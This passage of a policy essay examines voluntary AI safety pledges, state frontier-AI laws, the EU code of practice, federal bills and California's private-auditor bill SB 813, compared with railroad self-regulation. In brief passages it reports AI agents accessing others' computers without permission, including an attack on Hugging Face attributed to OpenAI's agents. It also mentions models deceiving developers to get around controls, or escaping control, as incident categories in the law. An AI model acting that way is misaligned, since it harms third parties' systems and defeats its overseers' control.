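3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess whether the controls work.
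4. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The point about computer systems was topical because Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models accessed other people's systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The phrase has no legal force, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers about what it does, and breaking a public promise might count as deception. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

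The companies choose their own auditors. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) complains that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can penalize anyone. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. Both criticisms seem right. An auditor hired to check one narrow set of controls could truthfully report that they work, even if the real danger lies outside them. INPO's reports stayed private too, but a federal agency could close a nuclear plant.

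The second point may be harder to carry out than it looks. On the day of the signing, Duball notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. According to emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. OpenAI apparently already had people who noticed the problem, but a monitoring team helps only if executives listen to it, so much depends on the board committee.

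The text says that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense, and the signatories committed to them whether or not that happens. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that this was "a start" and would not be the only thing they ever did.

### What has happened since

To follow up the agreement, the White House set up a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to do its work. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had commissioned the president's council of science advisers to study the risks. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not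 be tolerated".

The agreement had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies settled on those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is due to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting.

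The pledges to meet these deadlines are better described as voluntary than binding. Stan describes them as voluntary. So does Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, pointing out that the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim" to meet the deadlines. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but also writes that the consequences of missing one are unknown.

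The companies can probably meet these dates easily. They only have to sign a contract to hire an auditor, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work, so a board committee could meet in January with no audit to read. The controls must also monitor how models behave in "critical areas", a term Faisal says nobody has defined. If all six companies meet every deadline, that will show they were willing to set up oversight, but not that the oversight has found or fixed anything.

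In the same week, several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, signed ten principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles at Dumfries House in Scotland. They promised AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and stays under human control. LaCasse could not establish whether the principles bind anyone, and compliance with them would be very hard to score.

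### Were the companies trying to keep law away?

The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, which in 2025 openly offered voluntary cooperation as a substitute for state rules. In March it asked the Trump administration for a voluntary partnership between government and developers, along with relief from state AI laws. In August it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, suggesting that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. These proposals don't prove that OpenAI made its earlier safety promises for the same purpose.

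Other evidence is less direct. OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the White House and Seoul commitments. In 2024 all three also opposed a California bill that would have made large developers responsible for preventing catastrophes, which Governor Newsom vetoed. OpenAI said such rules should come from the federal government. A company that wanted to forestall regulation would sign the commitments and oppose the bill, but so would one that believed in the commitments and thought the bill was bad.

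Political donations are weak evidence for the same reason. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the Joint Commitment for the company and helped fund a political group that opposes state regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. These donations show what the donors wanted from legislators, but not why either company promised to test its models.

Developers have also asked for binding law, sometimes well before anyone forced them to. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May 2023 that he wanted a federal agency to license powerful models. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework, arguing that decisions about frontier AI should go through democratic processes. It listed the companies' voluntary commitments among the framework's "building blocks", presenting them as the beginning of a law rather than a reason to do without one.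 Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that Altman was meeting congressional leaders that week.

Anthropic endorsed California's frontier safety law in September 2025, before it passed. In November 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves. He also warned that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

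A company can ask for a law out of self-interest. Anthropic already pays for evaluators and risk reports, and a law would make its competitors pay too, much as Alcoa stood to gain from climate rules. The public need not worry about this motive, since companies may want a government to impose a costly safety standard on all of them, and the details of the law matter more.

In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes it. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than fifty people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers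 could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. He also thinks it could have forestalled stronger regulation, and he may well be right, because Congress seldom returns quickly to a subject it has just dealt with. But the bill's likely effects are weak evidence of what Anthropic intended.

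Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, said policymakers had asked for the draft bill, which put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language. He said it left out some things the company would like to see in law, and that the company's ideas on slowing AI down were too new to include. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that people who circulate a bill are telling Congress what they will settle for. That is a good point, since a legislator who hears that the most safety-minded developer will accept a weak bill has little reason to push for a strong one.

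Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Amodei's November proposals went further than the leaked text. The criticism may have influenced him, but he had already called for a slower pace in September, before the leak.

The motive behind the Joint Commitment is harder to judge. In September, Congress was at an impasse and Trump opposed new rules, so the companies had little federal legislation to forestall. A federal law became more likely in November, when Democrats won both chambers, and the deadlines followed a month later. That timing is consistent with an attempt to forestall legislation. But the task force had been at work since October and might have set dates anyway, and Trump can still veto a bill.

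The companies had other reasons to sign. Their agents had just broken into other people's computers, and a promise of audits might reassure customers and courts. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. Amodei says safety practices also help with hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

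Historians know what Allen wanted in 1883 largely because he wrote it down in letters and speeches to other railroad men. AI companies' private messages would be better evidence of what they want than their essays are, and lawsuits like the one against OpenAI may make some of those messages public.

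## Which AI company practices have become law?

The main company practice to become law is publishing a safety framework. California, New York and Illinois all require large AI developers to publish one, and to release a report with each new model. The states also added duties that went beyond most companies' promises, including deadlines for reporting incidents and, in Illinois, an annual outside audit. But each developer still writes its own framework, and none of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety for models. The European Union's rules are stricter, and Congress has not yet passed any.

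### What the states copied

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. In it, legislators found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, repeats this finding almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, uses much of the same text.

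All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties apply to "large" developers, which also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten topics, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about a dangerous one, how it protects model weights and how it uses outside evaluators.

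A developer also has to publish a report by the time it releases a new model. A large developer's report has to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part in them. Many companies already published such reports, usually called system cards, and a system card counts as compliance under all three laws.

This duty might have made Google publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro sooner. The laws exempt giving others access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, but Google would have had trouble claiming that exemption for a public release.

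### Following your own rules

The boiler code of 1915 gave one formula for the highest safe pressure, which every manufacturer had to use. A boiler law written like SB 53 would instead have required each manufacturer to publish its own formula and follow it.

Suppose two developers test whether a model helps novices make a dangerous virus. One developer's framework rules out releasing any model that raises the novices' success rate by more than 10 percentage points, while the other's allows up to 50. Each then builds a model that raises it by 30 points. If they release these models without further safeguards, only the stricter developer has broken the law, though the danger to the public is the same.

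A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic added conditions to its promise to pause. The law required developers to explain a change like that but did not forbid it.

Fining companies for breaking their own rules may encourage them to write vague ones. Anthropic had promised to test at fixed intervals, so it could tell when it once finished a round of tests three days late. Under SB 53, a lapse like that could be a violation, while a company that had promised to test "regularly" would face little risk of one.

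Still, the laws do more than repeat the voluntary promises. A large developer that has never published a framework now has to write one. It cannot quietly ignore its framework while the framework is in force, and it cannot make materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following it. (The laws excuse a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.)

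The fines are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and 0.01 percent for one that earns $10 billion a year. The embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably hurt a developer more than the fine.

### What the states added

The table shows the main differences between the laws. The Illinois penalties come from the version that the state Senate passed.

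| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

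A developer that operates in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

But the laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If criminals used a model to commit a thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold.

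A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, as long as the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test meant to provoke it. That may be the only way an incident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could qualify, assuming that nobody was hurt and the damage was well under $1 billion. So a developer may not have to report some of the accidents that regulators would most want to learn from.

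The laws also cover models that a developer uses internally but has not released. Normally every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is a useful addition because the voluntary government review mostly covered models about to be released. But the summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge them.

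### Finding out about violations

A state can't act on a broken promise it doesn't know about. Insiders exposed OpenAI's broken promise about computing power, so protecting employees who speak out could matter a good deal.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer with a different job who found the same problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. If a covered employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

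California also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for whistleblower reports, update the employee monthly, and report to officers and directors quarterly. The whistleblower section that the Illinois General Assembly considered is nearly a copy of California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, presents the channel as an improvement that Illinois made on California's law, but SB 53 already required it.

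New York's law has no such section, though MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts had one. Those drafts also required outside audits. Without either, New York may find it hard to tell whether a developer is following its own framework.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

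The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means publishing a framework and following it. In the virus example, the laxer developer could pass its audit. Certification may have done little for Responsible Care for the same reason. But the Illinois auditor also has to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to enforce the framework. Such an audit could reveal problems a company would rather not disclose.

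The law on audits also came before the widest voluntary promise to hire auditors. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, two months before six companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. The law already required all the large frontier developers among them to do so from 2028, so part of their September promise was to start early.

### How the bills got weaker

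California and New York both considered stricter laws. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he convened experts to recommend an alternative, and SB 53 followed from their report. In its analysis, a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "much narrower" than the vetoed bill and described its focus on transparency as "a very light-touch approach".

New York came closer to setting a required level of safety. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, September 2025) said the state's bill would bar releases posing "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents. Under such a rule, a court could have found a model too dangerous even if the developer's own framework allowed its release.

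Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, but only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point, since a developer would have little idea what "unreasonable" required. Legislators could have defined the term more precisely, but they replaced the bill's contents with a law close to California's and removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

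Illinois lawmakers added an audit requirement to their bill and kept it in the version they passed. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, from the local radio station Rewind 93.5, reports that legislators changed the audit terms in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others. They clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect company secrets. They also delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue.

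The companies probably supported the law because they were already doing most of what it required. A developer that already publishes a framework and hires evaluators loses little when these become legal duties. Its support is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a rule that forced it to hold back a model.

### Who can change the rules?

Legislatures can amend all three laws, but the states give their agencies different powers in the meantime. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology will review the definitions each year, but it can only recommend changes. If developers found ways to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, the department would have to persuade the legislature to lower the threshold.

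New York gave more power to a new office within its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules to carry out the law and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks directly. Developers pay its running costs. But the only duties the law expressly lets the office add are about providing information, so it probably could not set a maximum level of risk.

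Illinois's emergency management agency can recommend changes to the law. It must also identify federal rules that are at least as strict, and developers can comply with the state law by following those rules instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the federal rules would need to cover incident reports, catastrophic risk and independent audits. California and New York allow a similar substitution only for incident reporting. None of the three states accepts a company's private promise as a substitute.

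Developers still decide most of what their frameworks contain. The railroads had less control than this after 1918, because a federal commission could move time zone boundaries over their objections.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act sets the main duties and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

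Independent experts drafted the code over several rounds, with comments from hundreds of participants, including the developers. The European Commission published the final version in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires signatories to write a framework, much like the ones companies promised at the Seoul summit, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. Signatories must also make a first report of a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the kind of harm.

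Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies. One that doesn't must show the Commission in some other way, which may take more work and leave it less certain of the result.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the European code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, not the ones on transparency and copyright. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. But a year later, Meta signed the White House's Joint Commitment, which had no legal force. That fits the idea that companies sign more readily when a promise carries no legal risk, though Meta may have thought the European code was badly written.

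The Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

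The European approach still relies heavily on companies' judgment, because each signatory to the code proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the Act requires signatories to reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can object that a framework is too weak. In the virus example, California's attorney general could act against the laxer developer only if it broke its own framework, while the Commission could act because the framework allowed the release of a dangerous model.

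### The bills in Congress

Congress considered several national AI rules in 2026, and most of the debate was about whether they should override state laws. On 4 June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call, it would have stopped states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but still let them regulate how people use AI.

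The draft was stricter than the state laws in some ways. It would have required frontier developers to undergo two audits a year, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports, while Illinois requires one and California and New York require none. Developers could also have faced penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

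Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the national standards. But the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it. It would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on labeling AI-generated content.

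Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, had already started running ads in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that came closer to requiring a level of safety. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on its terms. Developers would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court.

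Under a duty of care, the developer in the virus example could not defend itself just by pointing to its own framework. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. But the negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear how careful a developer would need to be or how much power the government would have. The Republicans in the talks were John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. Amy Klobuchar was the senior Democrat. The negotiators also disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

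By November, some House proposals would instead have left stronger state laws in place. None of these federal proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The new Congress

Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the November elections made a strong law more likely. The day after the vote, he wrote that Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Even with 56 seats, they would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills need to overcome a filibuster.

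President Trump can also veto any federal bill (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*). If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override him. A national law will therefore probably need either Trump's agreement or a lot of Republican support, and Republicans may ask for preemption in return.

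Congresswoman Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed limits on AI and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hashim, a journalist, thinks AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Smith expects state laws to keep differing even if a federal standard follows.

### A floor or a ceiling?

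A national law could set a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling on how strict their rules can be. The June draft would have set a ceiling on rules for developing AI, at least for three years. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. He argued that states had protected people from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled.

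The usual argument for a ceiling is that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, take this argument seriously for frontier models because developers sell the same model nationwide. Building one is expensive, so it makes sense to check it once under one set of rules. They also think the federal government is better placed to build expertise on national security risks.

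So far, the state laws on frontier AI hardly conflict. A developer can write one framework for California, New York and Illinois, report incidents within 72 hours in all three, and publish the same system card. Illinois also requires an audit, but complying with that breaks no rule in the other two states. The railroads had a much better case for uniform rules when states required different couplers, since a car cannot easily have two kinds.

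Supporters of a ceiling could reply that the conflicts are still to come. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has usually stepped in after state rules began to multiply but before they became entrenched. In the late 1980s, for example, many states were considering their own rules on nutrition labels, so food manufacturers asked Congress to override state rules. Congress wrote strict national rules, which states could enforce but not change.

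Preemption can also replace a strict rule with a weak one. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law that banned state labeling rules and set a far weaker national standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that experts broadly agreed the food posed no additional risk, so the public may not have lost much. A weak national rule on dangerous AI models could do much more harm.

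A federal floor also has a drawback. If states could still add whatever rules they liked, developers would have less reason to support the law, and Congress might pass a weaker one or none at all. Companies often accept a strict national law because it protects them from state laws, and Fu and Phillips-Robins think federal regulation is most likely when that protection makes a compromise possible. The June draft's twice-yearly audits and daily fines suggest that a ceiling can at least come with stricter rules.

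State legislators also impose ceilings on local governments. SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois bill reserved frontier regulation for the state. Legislators who impose uniform rules on every city will find it hard to object to uniform rules in principle. But a state can usually amend its laws faster than Congress can, so a mistake in a state ceiling is easier to fix.

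In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on car pollution but let California, which had acted first, apply for permission to set stricter ones. Carmakers adapted to the two standards. A similar compromise for AI would let at least one state try tougher rules without making developers follow fifty different sets.

A federal ceiling on state rules is riskiest if the national law only requires companies to publish frameworks and follow them. Neither states nor federal agencies could then demand more, so only the developers could raise the standard until Congress acted again. The June draft's three-year limit would have reduced this risk, but if Congress had passed the draft at the start of 2027, states still could not have written new rules for developing models until 2030.

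## Does the railroad example support self-regulation of AI?

The railroad example supports leaving some AI standards to industry, mainly those that let different companies' products work together. It gives little support to self-regulation of dangerous models, because a developer that holds back puts itself at a disadvantage and its competitors may gain. Most advocates of private governance accept part of this. Their proposals give government a larger role than it had in 1883, though they differ on how much larger.

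### Fathom's version of 1883

In Freedman's one-paragraph account, passengers kept missing trains and collisions were becoming more frequent, so in 1883 "all U.S. railroad companies came together" to create four time zones, which have stayed much the same ever since. He is right about the main point, that private companies designed the zones and Congress adopted them thirty-five years later, but he gets several details wrong.

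The claim about collisions matters most. Railroads already used the telegraph to keep trains apart, as Bartky showed, so standard time mainly removed a nuisance for the railroads themselves. Their adoption of it therefore doesn't show that an industry will pay to protect other people.

The claim that every railroad took part is a smaller exaggeration, since nearly all had switched by the end of 1884. They agreed because they gave up so little by switching. Frontier AI developers would find it much harder to agree on a rule that made each of them lose months of sales.

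The time zones have kept their central meridians, but after 1918 a federal commission moved many of their boundaries. This gave lighter evenings to some towns where the railroads' boundaries had brought early sunsets. The commission's changes would have supported Freedman's argument, because he wants private experts to work under public supervision.

He also says Britain's railways adopted a common time in 1880, but they had done so in the 1840s. Greenwich time became the legal time in 1880, so the British railways were ahead of the law by about as long as the American railroads later were.

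In their later essay, Hadfield and Freedman credit the convention with standardizing track gauges and signaling as well as time. They do not mention couplers. The railroads' car managers also set a standard for these, but most companies did not fit them until Congress required it. This example would have supported Hadfield and Freedman's conclusion that private governance "reached its limits quickly" where it operated alone.

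### How a private regulator would work

Fathom wants states to license private auditors, which it calls multistakeholder regulatory organizations, or MROs. Each MRO would write its own standards and revise them as the technology changed. Developers could choose whether to apply, and those that passed would have some protection against negligence suits over injury or property damage. Freedman chose negligence law partly because every state has it, so what one state expects of a careful developer can influence the others.

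In Fathom's polling, 65 percent of voters said they would trust a coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to develop guardrails, compared with 50 percent for the companies alone and 45 percent for the federal government. But the bill Fathom later sponsored called for MROs independent of the AI industry, which are somewhat different from the coalition described in the poll.

That bill was California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The attorney general would have licensed MROs for three years at a time, based on their staff, their independence and their plans for auditing. Each plan would have had to cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping their developers' control. Nobody could have won damages for an injury or property damage caused by a product that an MRO had certified, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

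The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes a hypothetical company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and sends its cars out anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could hold neither the company nor the software's developer liable. The company would also have a reason not to look for problems, since not knowing about them would help it show that it had not meant any harm.

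This was a serious flaw. Certification was voluntary, so Fathom needed to offer developers a reward, but the reward removed one of their main reasons to stay careful once certified.

### Would certifiers compete to be lenient?

The committee also warned that MROs competing for clients would lower their standards. Suppose a strict certifier would attract four clients and a lenient one ten, all paying the same fee. Even if a lenient certifier loses all its fees when caught, the state has to catch it more than 60 percent of the time for a strict certifier to earn more. An attorney general who waited for a disaster would catch very few lenient certifiers, since most of their certificates would never lead to one.

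Hadfield and Freedman answer this with a version in which the government defines the outcomes it wants, examines each organization's methods before licensing it, and revokes the license if the methods become obsolete or the organization loses its independence. They also expect insurers to charge verified developers less. An insurer that pays for accidents has good reason to want strict verification, and insurance seems to have helped with nuclear plants. But under the original SB 813, a certified developer would seldom have had to pay for an accident, so neither it nor its insurer would have had much reason to want strict verification.

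Changing who pays the certifier would be a more direct remedy. Anthropic suggested government or pooled funding in a June 2026 policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). An evaluator paid from a pool would not lose income by failing a particular developer.

Public control in the original bill was weak too. The attorney general had to license at least one organization and could not change its plan, and each applicant would audit its own independence. Fathom told the Senate committee that only a handful of groups, including itself, were likely to qualify. Its argument could still be right, but a group that hopes to do the certifying is not a neutral judge of how strict the licensing should be.

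Industry groups also disliked the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet complained that it shut companies out of the MROs, while other critics of Fathom feared that industry would capture these new regulators.

### What became of SB 813

SB 813 became law in September 2026, but by then legislators had removed the legal protection that was supposed to attract developers.

| Version | Who approves the private auditors? | What does a developer gain? |
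|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | A full defense against injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | The attorney general, with new rules on conflicts of interest | A presumption that it took due care, which evidence could overturn |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using criteria from a new seven-member commission | An assessment against voluntary safety standards, with no presumption in court |
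| As signed | California's Government Operations Agency | An audit that a court can consider |

The bill had already changed substantially after the first hearing. In the self-driving case, the revised presumption would have protected only the software's developer, and the family could have overcome it with evidence of carelessness. The bill then stalled. In January 2026 the Senate passed a rewritten version by 31 votes to 7, which renamed the MROs "independent verification organizations" (IVOs).

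The June 2026 version would have had a commission write safety standards for AI systems. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, transport, finance and everything else. The objection was reasonable, and the final law drops the commission and its safety standards.

The law Governor Newsom signed, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to publish criteria for designating IVOs by January 2028, covering their expertise, independence and conflicts of interest. An IVO can accept payment from the company it assesses if the payment does not depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

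This gives developers very little they did not already have. The Consumer Attorneys of California had opposed the original bill, arguing that courts could already consider whether a company followed good standards. The final law more or less adopts their position.

On the same day, Newsom signed a companion bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. So California will have a list of approved auditors but no law requiring developers to use one. BSA, a software industry group, argued in August that the state should first decide whether and where it needed independent verification. The auditors may get some customers from Illinois, where the law requires large developers to hire outside auditors from 2028.

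Versions of Fathom's idea survive elsewhere. Hadfield and Freedman mention an Ohio bill that would give verified developers a presumption of reasonable care. Under the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal center would have licensed the IVOs, and large frontier developers would have had to use them. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that NetChoice, a tech industry group, worried about trade secrets, while Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. The draft act resembled the inspection of railroad couplers much more than anything the General Time Convention did.

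### Industry first, Congress later

In *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026), Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, expects industry self-regulation to become one of the main ways of governing AI in the United States, at least for now. He argues that Congress is slow and divided, that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened federal agencies, and that AI policy changes with each president.

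He has in mind more than voluntary codes. At the strict end, an industry organization would write enforceable rules, audit its members and punish violators by expelling them, withdrawing their certification or cutting off their access to a market. Government could help by tying its purchases to the organization's benchmarks. If state laws became conflicting or excessive, Congress could later write the industry's rules into federal law and override the state laws.

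This resembles what happened between 1883 and 1918, except that Congress changed the railroads' rules when it made them law. It kept the time zones but gave a commission control of their boundaries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress seldom overrides state law without replacing it with a federal rule, so an industry that wants preemption should expect Congress to write some rules of its own.

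Gavoor openly acknowledges that companies regulate themselves partly to forestall legislation. City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, quotes him as writing that the threat of outside regulation diminishes when industries adopt "genuinely effective" regimes. Its review recommends his approach to tech executives as almost a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

That may be fine if the regime is effective, but legislators have to be able to tell whether it is. Finding out could take years, as it did with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. In the meantime, an AI industry body with a rulebook and a staff of auditors could look impressive without preventing much harm.

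The railroads' experience suggests that success in one area does not keep government out of others. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, four years after the railroads reset their clocks, because people objected to their rates. Nobody seems to have considered the railroads' success with timekeeping a reason to let them set their own rates.

### A FINRA for AI

The usual model for a strict industry body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a similar body to vet AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The accord developers signed with the White House in September did not include one.

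The government gained more control over FINRA's model of self-regulation over time, according to an August 2026 commentary from the Cato Institute. In 1934 Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door" that it hoped never to use. But self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress kept the private bodies but gave the SEC power over many more of the exchanges' rules and punishments.

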